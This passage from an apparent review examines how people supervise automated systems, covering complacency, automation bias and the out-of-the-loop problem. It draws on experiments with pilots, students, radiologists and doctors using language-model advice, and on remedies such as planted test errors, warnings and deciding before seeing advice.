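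Their model also implied that the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas in the calculation above the best interval changes with reliability. An optimum always depends on the costs and failure patterns the modeller assumes, so "optimal" monitoring is only as objective as those assumptions.

People can also look too often. *Supervisory sampling and control* reports an experiment in which people chose when to sample a changing signal and were penalized for each sample. They tended to avoid long gaps between samples, even when the best strategy called for them. Sampling was their main job, as monitoring was for the 1993 participants who did nothing else. Both results suggest that people watch closely enough, or too closely, when watching is their main job, and that they start to watch too little when it is one job among several.

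### Recording where people look

Eye-tracking lets researchers measure how much people watch a machine without waiting for someone to miss a failure. According to *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), the main measures are how often and for how long a person looks at the part of the screen that shows the automated task. Researchers usually interpret more looking as less trust. Attempts to infer trust from the pattern of eye movements have given inconsistent results.

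The method shows how often people look but not how often they should, so it meets half of Moray and Inagaki's demand. It also cannot show whether people took in what they looked at. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* attempts to use eye movements during a supervisory task to distinguish people who have disengaged from people whose vigilance has declined, since a simple count of looks could confuse the two.

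Experimenters can avoid some of these difficulties by hiding the information. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, had 88 engineering students supervise the simulated life-support system of a spacecraft. An automated aid diagnosed each fault under a consent arrangement, carrying out the repair only if the student confirmed. To check the diagnosis, the student had to click on readings such as tank levels and flow rates, each of which then stayed visible for 10 seconds. The experimenters could therefore record which readings a student opened before confirming.

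They also had a clear standard for checking, because they knew which readings a student needed to verify each diagnosis and had told the students always to check, as the aid was not perfect. Over two hours, students who had not yet seen the aid fail opened 92.0 per cent of the necessary readings. This was less than the instructions required, but checking did not collapse, nor did it decline significantly from one half-hour to the next.

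The students' trust in the aid changed more than their checking did. Trust rose as the aid kept giving correct diagnoses, then fell sharply after its first failure, to slightly below where it had started. The setting probably favoured checking, since the students had passed a test on diagnosing faults by hand, had just received a warning, and could open the readings with a click. Unlike some operators at work, they had not already read thousands of diagnoses and were not finishing a night shift.

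### When checking does not pay

A supervisor with attention to spare may also stop checking because the checks take more effort than they save. Suppose that checking an action takes 1 unit of effort, an error does harm equivalent to 500 units, and a check catches 80 per cent of errors. If a share e of the actions is wrong, each check saves 0.8 × 500 × e, or 400e units, on average. Checking is worthwhile only if 400e is greater than 1, which means that more than 1 action in 400 is wrong.

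The table compares the total cost of checking all 1,000 actions with the cost of checking none. The cost of checking includes the cost of errors the checks miss.

| Wrong actions per 1,000 | Cost if the supervisor checks everything | Cost if the supervisor checks nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| 2.5 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| 1 | 1,100 | 500 |

When 1 action in 1,000 is wrong, the supervisor saves 600 units by not looking and lets every error through. The supervisor can still refuse an action but never does, so the system is only as safe as it would be without a supervisor.

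Improving the machine can therefore increase the number of errors that do harm. Suppose it makes 3 errors per 1,000 actions and the supervisor checks every action, so that 0.6 errors get through on average. An improved version makes only 2 errors per 1,000. Checking is no longer worth the effort, so the supervisor stops and both errors get through, more than three times as many as before. The combined total of effort and harm still falls, from 1,300 units to 1,000, because the supervisor saves so much effort. But this trade is worthwhile only if the person who saves the effort also suffers the errors.

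Supervisors often don't bear the full loss from an error. A pilot shares the passengers' risk, but an office clerk doesn't take the trip that the program booked for the wrong date. Suppose the supervisor bears only a tenth of the loss, so they lose 50 units from an error and other people lose 450. A check then saves the supervisor 40e units, where e is the share of actions that are wrong, and is worthwhile for them only if more than 1 action in 40 is wrong.

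If 1 action in 100 is wrong, the supervisor loses 500 units by checking nothing and 1,100 by checking everything, so they check nothing. Other people then lose 4,500 units instead of 900, which brings the total loss to 5,000 units instead of 2,000. When between 1 action in 400 and 1 in 40 is wrong, the supervisor is better off not checking, even though checking would reduce the total loss.

The same behaviour is therefore optimal if we count only the supervisor's losses, but deficient if we count everyone's. Moray and Inagaki were right that nobody can identify complacency without a standard, but someone also has to decide whose losses the standard includes. If a supervisor's job is to protect other people, it should include those people's losses.

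The calculation also assumes that the supervisor knows the error rate. If a software update raises it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, a supervisor who never checks will learn of the change only from the damage. Checking a random 1 in 20 actions will reveal an error about once every 2,500 actions, during which the machine will have made about 25 errors. Such spot checks use only 50 units per 1,000 actions and give a reason to resume full checking, but they are slow. They help most with silent errors, such as a payment to the wrong account that nobody would otherwise notice for months.

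### Varying the machine's reliability

The 1993 experiment suggests a remedy, since people caught more failures when the automation's reliability alternated. Making an aircraft's automation worse for 10 minutes at a time would be dangerous, but a system can plant harmless test errors instead. Airport security systems do this by projecting pictures of weapons onto images of real luggage. The planted errors make targets less rare and let the employer measure what share of the planted errors the supervisor catches.

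In the example with 1 real error in 1,000 actions, a check costs 1 unit and saves 0.4. If the employer also plants 10 test errors per 1,000 actions, checking becomes worthwhile for the supervisor once missing a test error costs them at least 75 units, perhaps through a lost bonus. The employer is then paying for checks that cost more than the real errors they prevent, which makes sense only if the supervisor's own costs leave out much of the harm from real errors.

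### Returning the task to the person

Another remedy is to return the automated task to the supervisor from time to time. This is a form of adaptive automation, in which work shifts between person and machine as circumstances change. In *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues present adaptive automation as a possible way to keep the benefits of automation while reducing its drawbacks, such as complacency and a weaker ability to return to manual control.

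Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested the remedy with a flight simulation like the one from 1993. Participants tracked a target and managed fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. In the middle of the second of three half-hour sessions, one group monitored the engines by hand for 10 minutes. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly did so. Control groups kept the automation throughout.

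All the groups detected few automation failures during the first 40 minutes. Two groups then did the task manually for 10 minutes, and both caught significantly more failures than before once the automation resumed. The manual work improved monitoring even when the task was returned only to those who needed it.

The experiment ended about 40 minutes after the manual period, so it cannot show how often a supervisor would need another one. The remedy also requires work that a person can still do by hand, such as flying for 10 minutes without the autopilot. A clerk could not take over for 10 minutes from a program that compares thousands of fares a second.

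### Letting trainees see failures

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained people on a simulated process-control task with an automated aid for diagnosing faults, and exposed some of them to rare failures of the aid during training. These trainees later checked the aid's diagnoses significantly more thoroughly than the others did, but the exposure did not eliminate complacency.

Reichenbach and colleagues found a similar effect from a failure during the work. The aid gave half of their students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Among the students who then worked with it for two hours, those who had seen this early failure opened 97.4 per cent of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0 per cent for the others. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of the 44 students who had seen the early failure accepted it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not.

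The number of correct diagnoses between failures, either 5 or 20, made no significant difference. This is encouraging because it suggests that the lesson of the earlier failure survived a run of good results, but with only 11 wrong acceptances in total, the experiment could easily have missed a gradual decline. The result also weakens the idea that complacency simply grows with each success, since having seen any failure at all mattered more than the number of correct diagnoses that followed.

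All the students had been warned, so a warning alone was evidently not enough. People seem to learn something from an actual failure that they don't learn from a warning, perhaps that the aid can look the same when it is wrong as when it is right. Such a failure is easy to include in training, and unlike planted errors, it doesn't interrupt real work. But Reichenbach and colleagues followed their students for a single working session, and an operator may go years before the next failure.

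## Automation bias: following the machine against the evidence

Watching a machine closely does not always prevent a mistake. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, 11 students accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis, and 5 of them had first opened every reading they needed to reject it.

Automation bias covers these five students as well as the six who had not checked everything. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, use the term for errors that come from treating automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The heuristic, or rule of thumb, is that whatever the machine reports is true, and that if it reports nothing, all is well. People make omission errors when they fail to act on a problem because the machine did not report it, and commission errors when they follow a wrong recommendation from the machine although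 contrary evidence was available.

A clerk makes an omission error if her travel program doesn't flag an expired passport and she never looks at the date. She makes a commission error if the program recommends a Tuesday flight for a Monday meeting and she books it, even though the calendar open beside her shows the meeting's date.

### Bias, complacency and sensible reliance

Complacency concerns how much people monitor a program, while automation bias concerns how they make decisions. The two overlap, since a clerk who has stopped checking passport dates is complacent and likely to make omission errors. But a clerk who reads every line of every booking can still show automation bias by believing the program when the calendar contradicts it.

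Following a machine that turns out to be wrong is not always bias. Suppose a computer is right 90 per cent of the time and a gauge 80 per cent, that their errors are independent, and that only two answers are possible. The probability that the computer is right and the gauge wrong is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the probability of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The computer is therefore right in 0.18/0.26, or 69 per cent, of their disagreements. A supervisor who always sides with it is relying on it sensibly but will still be wrong in the other 31 per cent. To demonstrate bias, an experimenter has to make sure that the contrary evidence was more reliable than the machine.

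People also overlook things and misread dials when no machine is advising them. Only a comparison with people who do the same task unaided can show how many of the errors are due to the aid.

### Approving a wrong action and letting it run

When the computer needs a person's consent to act, the damage comes from commission errors, because somebody has to approve the wrong action. When the computer acts unless a person objects, a supervisor can make a commission error without doing anything. A supervisor who reads the announcement of a wrong action, has reason to doubt it and lets it pass has still followed a wrong recommendation.

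Omission errors can do damage whether the computer needs a person's approval to act or acts unless a person vetoes it. For example, when a pilot changes the runway, the flight computer deletes altitude restrictions, and the pilot may take the lack of a warning as a sign that nothing else has changed. Neither arrangement helps when the machine fails to propose a needed action, because the person then has nothing to approve or veto.

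Most experiments on commission errors ask people to carry out or confirm what the machine recommends, so they are direct evidence about consent but only indirect evidence about vetoes. With a veto, objecting takes more effort than going along, which probably makes commission errors more common. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions in a labelling task. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong accepted more wrong suggestions.

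### Pilots and a false engine fire

Mosier and colleagues had 25 airline pilots fly a simulator with a highly computerised cockpit. At several points, the automation failed to carry out an instruction properly, such as a change of altitude, heading or radio frequency, and gave no warning. The displays showed the discrepancy, but the pilots missed about 55 per cent of these failures.

The simulator also produced a false warning of an engine fire while the other engine indications were normal. Every pilot who received the warning shut the engine down. In a questionnaire, the same pilots said that the warning alone would not establish a fire, and that throttling the engine back would be safer than shutting it down. Acting on weak evidence could have been sensible, because a real fire is far more dangerous than an unnecessary shutdown, but these pilots had acted on less evidence than they themselves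 considered enough.

Mosier and colleagues report that pilots were also likely to "remember" seeing other expected signs of a fire that the simulator had not shown. This matters to anyone who investigates an approval afterwards, because a supervisor who says she checked the gauges may sincerely believe it.

The experiment was small. No group flew the same events without automation, so the 55 per cent may include failures that pilots would have missed anyway.

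### Students with and without an aid

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, supplied the missing comparison between people with and without an automated aid. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. Skitka also describes the experiment in a report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*.

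Each student faced 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters told the students with the aid that it could make both kinds of error, and that the gauges and map were always right. These students therefore never had a good reason to follow the aid when a gauge contradicted it.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, or 41 per cent. Students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3 per cent. The aid's wrong instructions led to an average of 3.92 commission errors out of six, or 65 per cent. Only one student made none, and nearly a quarter made all six.

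Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. The aid itself was right on 88. The students' total was close to the aid's because they responded correctly to about 5.6 of the 12 events it got wrong, but incorrectly to about 5 of the 88 it got right. An employer who looked only at the total would miss that people had become much worse at handling the events the aid got wrong, when they were most needed.

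The aid failed far more often than an aircraft's warning system does, and overlooking a gauge had no consequences for the students. But they knew the aid was imperfect and could check it by glancing at the same screen, which should have made its errors easier to catch.

### Looking without taking it in

In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey attribute both automation bias and complacency to competition between tasks for attention. People who give little attention to whatever the machine seems to be handling overlook problems it fails to detect, and when its advice is wrong, they do not take in the reading that contradicts it. Each time their inattention has no bad consequences, they have less reason to attend to the machine next time.

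Skitka tested part of this idea before the review appeared. A student who followed the aid against a gauge might not have looked at the gauge, or might have looked and given it less weight because it was not a computer. To separate these possibilities, Skitka gave 70 other students a written description of an emergency in which a flight computer reports a fire in engine 1 while the gauges show that engine 2 is failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which gave different figures for how often the computer and the gauges were right.

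They generally followed whichever source was more reliable. The average was 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), so people who could see both sources and knew how reliable each was did not favour the computer. The commission errors in the joystick experiment therefore look more like a failure to check than a belief that computers are more reliable.

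Two further stories, one about a car and the other about a nuclear power plant, complicated this. In each, one source reported a problem while the other reported none. The students again had no general preference for the computer, but they tended to believe whichever source called for action. In the nuclear story, they leaned towards the computer when it recommended shutting down the reactor, and almost equally towards the gauges when those pointed to a shutdown. In the earlier experiments, the computer generally recommended an action while the instruments implied a different action or none, so some of the commission errors may have come from a preference for action.

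Imaginary emergencies with printed reliability figures are very different from work in a control room. Reichenbach and colleagues tested this more directly by asking the five students who had opened every necessary reading what they had seen. Four could not report it correctly. Three of them said that a flow of nitrogen had been at its standard level, when it was much lower. The fourth could not recall how two readings compared, although the computer's log showed that the student had opened both. Among the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only 4 had similar gaps.

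These four students clicked on the right displays, as they had done all session, but they seem not to have taken in the readings, or perhaps they misread them as the values that the aid's diagnosis implied. This fits the attentional account if attention means more than looking at a display. A log showing that a supervisor opened the relevant page therefore does not prove that she examined it.

The fifth student remembered the contradictory readings correctly, confirmed the diagnosis anyway and could not give a clear reason. The attentional account does not explain this decision. Work in which the evidence needs interpretation is a bigger problem for the account than one case in 88. Unlike a gauge with a red zone, a shadow on an X-ray can be hard to interpret however long one looks at it, and a suggestion may change what an attentive person sees there.

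### Doctors and wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that the experimenters had chosen but presented as coming from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. The radiologists had to look at the mammograms to do the task, so a failure to look is unlikely to explain the drop. Experience helped, presumably because experts had a firmer view of their own, but it did not protect them fully.

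Language models give advice in fluent prose, with reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors, all with 20 hours of training in using AI and judging its output, diagnosed six written cases. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, which were unaltered for half of the doctors. The researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations available to the other half.

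The doctors whose advice contained planted errors scored 14.0 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment. If they did as well as the other doctors on the three cases with unaltered advice, they must have scored about 28 points lower on the other three. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the advice may have been larger.

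The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show how far the bad advice lowered doctors' performance below their unaided level. It shows that doctors do worse with bad advice than with good advice, which would be true of any advice that influenced them. Some of that gap may come from the good advice helping the doctors who received it.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, avoided this problem by recording each doctor's answer before and after the advice. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology first answered multiple-choice questions on their own. They then saw a language model's answer with links to its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could revise their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. In the 48 cases where the doctor was right at first and the model was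 wrong, the doctor gave up the right answer 17 times.

When doctors thought none of the cited sources supported the model's wrong answer, they kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. These doctors were weighing evidence, and it misled them. But the researchers did not assign supportive sources at random. A doctor who was already half persuaded may have judged the sources more kindly, so the comparison does not prove that the citations caused the change of mind.

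### Does knowing about AI help?

Training did not fully protect the doctors in Pakistan from automation bias, so knowledge of AI may protect people less than one would hope. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) examined this with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft in a simulated military task and could change their answers after seeing advice from a person or an AI.

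People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. A short course could therefore move people from aversion to over-reliance. Reliance also depended on how difficult the task was and whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent or still in testing. But the participants were members of the public, and general knowledge of AI is different from knowing when a particular system fails.

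The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias, but it treats the evidence as early. This caution seems right, because most of the trials with doctors are small, use written cases, and plant errors far more often than a good model would make them.

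### People who rejected the machine's errors

Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a computed risk score to help decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores staff saw with the correct ones. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

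This case deserves more weight than another laboratory task because the work had real consequences and the errors arose by accident. Unlike the radiologists, the staff had also spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they had formed an impression from information that did not come from the score.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants made a personnel decision after receiving a prediction attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whichever source it was attributed to. This pattern did not appear among the civil servants, who took part shortly after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm.

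Alon-Barkat and Busuioc correctly conclude that they found no automation bias in their sense of the term. But if people defer equally to a wrong algorithm and a wrong expert, a supervisor will still approve the algorithm's mistakes. Her equal deference to a colleague would not make a consent arrangement any safer.

Medicine also provides contrary evidence. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* examined whether doctors who received a chatbot's assessments had copied them. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish their notes from those of doctors without the chatbot. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the test could easily miss a few bad suggestions that doctors adopted among many good ones.

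### Rejecting good advice

People also ignore machines that are right. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people became less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. They called this algorithm aversion.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly gave some doctors access to a language model on top of their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 doctors had median scores of 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with access either did not get good answers from it or did not believe the ones they got.

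The doctors in the dermatology study made both mistakes. They gave up right answers in 17 of 48 cases and failed to adopt the model's right answer in 61 of the 171 cases where they had started out wrong. So telling them to trust the machine less would have prevented some errors and caused others. A supervisor needs to tell good proposals from bad ones, which she can't do by being generally suspicious or confident.

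### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers count. Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) dropped a correct estimate for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. The rate was the same under time pressure, although the estimates seemed to be further off. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 12 harmful adoptions of a wrong AI reading in 5,264 readings, or 0.2 per cent. But the AI was right in most of those readings, so following it could not have caused an error in them.

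| Study | Harmful errors after wrong advice | Share of the occasions when they could occur |
|---|---|---|
| Skitka, students with an aid | 3.92 of 6 on average | 65% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 17 of 48 | 35% |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | 11 of 88 | 12.5% |
| *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model* | 12 of 120 wrong readings | At least 10% |
| *Stuck on Suggestions* | 38 of 560 assessments, including those with right advice | More than 7% |

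The lung figure is a minimum because some pathologists would have been wrong in those 120 cases anyway, so the model's advice could not have turned a right answer into a wrong one. Seen this way, the lung trial is still encouraging, but it no longer looks 300 times as safe as the joystick experiment. Its total is low mainly because the model was wrong in only 2.3 per cent of the readings. If the model got worse, harmful adoptions would probably rise with its errors.

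The rest of the difference seems to depend on whether people have evidence of their own that they can interpret with confidence. The hotline staff had the call itself as evidence. The dermatology doctors had already committed to an answer, and they nearly always kept it if the sources looked irrelevant. An inexperienced radiologist looking at an ambiguous shadow had little basis for rejecting the suggestion. The joystick students had perfect evidence but were too busy, or too used to the aid, to consult it. This explanation fits the studies reasonably well, but they also differ in many other ways, and none varied the quality of people's own evidence while holding all else constant.

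The explanation is discouraging for a supervisor of automated actions, because often all her information about an action comes from the machine's request.

### Accountability and a second person

Mosier and colleagues tested an obvious remedy, holding people responsible for what they approve, by telling some of their pilots that they were accountable. This had no significant effect on the pilots' performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation did check it more and make fewer errors, whether or not the experimenters had told them they were accountable. This feeling may make people careful, but it may also just be more common among careful people.

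In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors than those held accountable for neither. An experimenter's demand for accountability added little for airline pilots, perhaps because they already risk their licences and their lives when they fly. A clerk who answers to nobody for a wrong booking has more room to improve. But if her manager counts only the requests she clears, accountability will give her a reason to approve them faster.

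Another idea is to add a second person. Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs in the same kind of simulated flight. One member of each pair flew while the other helped to monitor and did multiplication problems, to imitate a co-pilot's other duties. The pairs made as many omission and commission errors as the students working alone. Each member may have relied on the other as well as on the aid, and both saw the same announcement on the same screen. A second person with different information might do better, but the experiment did not test this.

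### Warnings about errors

The same experiment compared three kinds of training. Some students learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, others that they must, and a third group learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. For half the students, the word "Verify" also appeared with each of the aid's instructions.

| Training | Average commission errors out of 6 |
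|---|---|
| Could verify | 3.84 |
| Must verify | 3.31 |
| Learned about the two errors | 2.59 |

Only explaining the errors made a reliable difference. The order to verify did not, and neither did the word on the screen, which people probably stopped noticing after the first few announcements. Even the best group followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions, and no training reduced omission errors. This makes sense, since a wrong instruction can remind people of the warning, but an omission error begins with no event to remind them.

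A warning may work better if it appears only when there is reason for doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 and planted errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. For each case, this group saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light, which the researchers derived from the ratings of three other language models.

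The doctors with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9. Qazi and colleagues tested the cues together, so the trial does not show which of them helped. The traffic light also replaces some of the doctor's judgement with output from other models. If those models make the same mistake as the first, the light will be green, and the doctor will have even less reason to check.

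### Explanations

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether showing an AI's reasons helps people reject its wrong advice. In their study, 457 clinicians diagnosed written cases with chest X-rays. Advice from a deliberately biased AI lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points compared with no advice. When pictures highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the AI, accuracy fell by 9.1 points, and the 2.2-point improvement could have been chance. *AI Consilium* (2026), which tests language models as a panel of medical advisers, cites the study as a reason not to expect a strong model to improve a doctor's decisions.

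Explanations can even do harm. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that they made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. The wrong answers with plausible sources seem to have had a similar effect on the dermatology doctors.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had better results with mazes, where explanations reduced over-reliance when they made an answer much easier to check than to work out alone. Anyone can see at once whether a route drawn through a hard maze crosses a wall. A highlighted patch on an X-ray doesn't make the answer as easy to check, because it takes a radiologist to say whether the patch means disease. Supervisors therefore benefit from explanations that let them spot a mistake with the knowledge and time they have. For a flight booking, showing the travel date next to the meeting date would help more than a paragraph on why the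 program chose the airline.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

People can also form their own view before the machine gives its answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several designs that force people to think, including one in which they decided before seeing the AI's advice. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than simple explanations did, but people liked them less, and they helped mainly those who enjoy demanding mental work.

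Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested 70 doctors who saw an AI's analysis either before or after giving their own answers. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85 per cent. Those who answered first scored 75 per cent, which rose to 82 per cent when they revised their answers after seeing the analysis. The overall difference between the two groups' final scores was not significant, but doctors who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

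The trial cannot show whether making an independent judgement first would have protected the doctors from bad advice. The researchers did not plant any errors, and the AI alone did at least as well as the doctors with its help. Relying on advice that good raises the score, which could explain why the result looks like evidence against deciding first.

It did reveal a problem with the AI. When the doctors went first, the AI received their answers along with the case, and in a sample of cases its supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time. When the AI went first, this happened in 3 per cent. A doctor who sees the AI agree with her may take this as confirmation, when the AI is partly repeating her own answer. The designers could prevent this by giving the AI the case without the doctor's answer.

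A supervisor who works out the right action in each of 1,000 cases before reading the machine's proposals does all the work the machine was supposed to save. She could do this only for a small random sample, or for the few actions that would be hardest to undo, and accept that she will judge the others with the machine's answer already in mind.

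## Whether higher automation leaves people less able to step in

A supervisor who notices that a machine has gone wrong still has to do something about it. Refusing one bad booking takes a click, but if the travel program breaks down on a Monday morning, the clerk must arrange the trips herself. She may not know which ones the program had half finished, and after a year of watching it she may have forgotten how to change a ticket. This is the out-of-the-loop problem, and many researchers treat it as a reason to avoid the upper levels of automation. Their argument has three steps:

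1. The more the machine does, the less the supervisor takes part in the work.
2. Supervisors who take less part know less about the current situation and lose the skill to do the work themselves.
3. People therefore handle failures worst where automation is highest.

Awareness and skill might drop once, when a person stops doing the job by hand, and then stay about the same as the machine takes over more of it. If so, a clerk whose program waits for her approval would be no better prepared for a breakdown than one whose program acts unless she objects. To support the claim that higher automation leaves people less able to step in, researchers have to make the automation fail at several levels of automation and compare how well people take over.

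### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge makes an early and influential version of the argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants. Like Kaber and Endsley, she objects that designers leave operators with the tasks that could not be automated, including taking over when something goes wrong.

Experienced operators can move a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones make it swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has only monitored the process for a long time may control it like a beginner. If the process then starts to swing, the operator cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was wrong. The plant is probably also behaving unusually when the operator takes over, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

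People need knowledge of the plant to find a fault, and they recall that knowledge less easily the less they use it. Bainbridge doubts that they can learn it in a classroom, because it develops through trying things and seeing what happens. She reports a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

Someone running a plant by hand also has a mental picture of its current state, made up of predictions and decisions rather than raw readings. This picture takes time to form, so manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a computer must act on very little information.

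Bainbridge drew on other people's research and did not compare levels of automation herself. She describes a loss of awareness and a loss of skill. A supervisor can lose track of a situation in minutes and catch up again in half an hour, while a well-practised skill may take months or years to fade. An afternoon's experiment can therefore measure the loss of awareness much better than the loss of skill.

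### Awareness at different levels

Situation awareness means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had an expert system take over a navigation task and then made it fail. Low awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The loss of awareness depended on how much control people had kept, and they thought its most likely cause was the change from working things out to passively taking in the results. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) report in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that performance fell most in a group whose expert system needed their consent to act.

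Kaber and Endsley found a less orderly pattern. Thirty students had to remove coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached its centre, with automation set at the ten levels of Endsley and Kaber's scale. In some trials, the automation failed three times and the student worked by hand for a minute. In others, the experimenters froze the screen and asked the student what was happening.

Students recovered worst from failures at levels 3 and 8, so recovery did not simply get worse as the computer did more. At level 3, the person makes all the choices and the computer only carries them out, while at level 8 the computer makes the final choice. Both levels let students line up boxes in advance, and Kaber and Endsley think this planning distracted them from the failure.

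Students understood the state of the task better at automation levels 6, 8, 9 and 10, where they did not have to choose the strategy by themselves, than at the other levels or under manual control. Kaber and Endsley attribute this to the lighter workload. At level 8, students understood the situation relatively well but still recovered badly from failures, which does not fit well with the argument that poor awareness causes poor recovery. Each student did only two trials with failures, which means about six such trials per level, so the detailed ranking of the levels may not be reliable.

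Whether automation improves or worsens awareness depends on where people direct the attention it frees. The students in this experiment had little to do with theirs except watch the boxes, but supervisors at work often have other things to do. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of research on drivers, reports that when drivers did other tasks, their awareness was worse than in manual driving, both with cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead and with highly automated driving. A highly automated car gives the driver far more opportunity to look away. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe earlier findings on partly automated cars as mixed, with only some experiments showing a marked increase in glances away from the road.

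An experiment on releasing weapons more directly supports the usual argument that higher automation leaves people less able to step in. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), participants responded faster to a monitoring task when the computer found the target and they controlled the weapon than when the whole job was automated. The faster responses suggest they were more alert, but don't show how well they would have taken over.

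### Going back to manual work

Manzey and colleagues tested how people returned to manual work after using one of three levels of automation. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system that Reichenbach and colleagues also used. The session had five 40-minute blocks. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks, and three of the four groups had an automated aid in the middle three.

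One aid only diagnosed faults. A second also listed the actions needed to deal with them. A third carried out those actions once the student confirmed, which is a consent arrangement. Each aid gave a wrong diagnosis near the end of the fourth block, after 18 correct ones.

| What the aid did | Average time to identify a fault | Students who accepted the wrong diagnosis | Manual control of the system afterwards |
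|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed | 28.3 seconds | 6 of 14 | Better than at the start |
| Diagnosed and listed actions | 28.5 seconds | 7 of 14 | Better than at the start |
| Diagnosed, listed actions and carried them out after confirmation | 20.9 seconds | 5 of 14 | Slightly worse than at the start |

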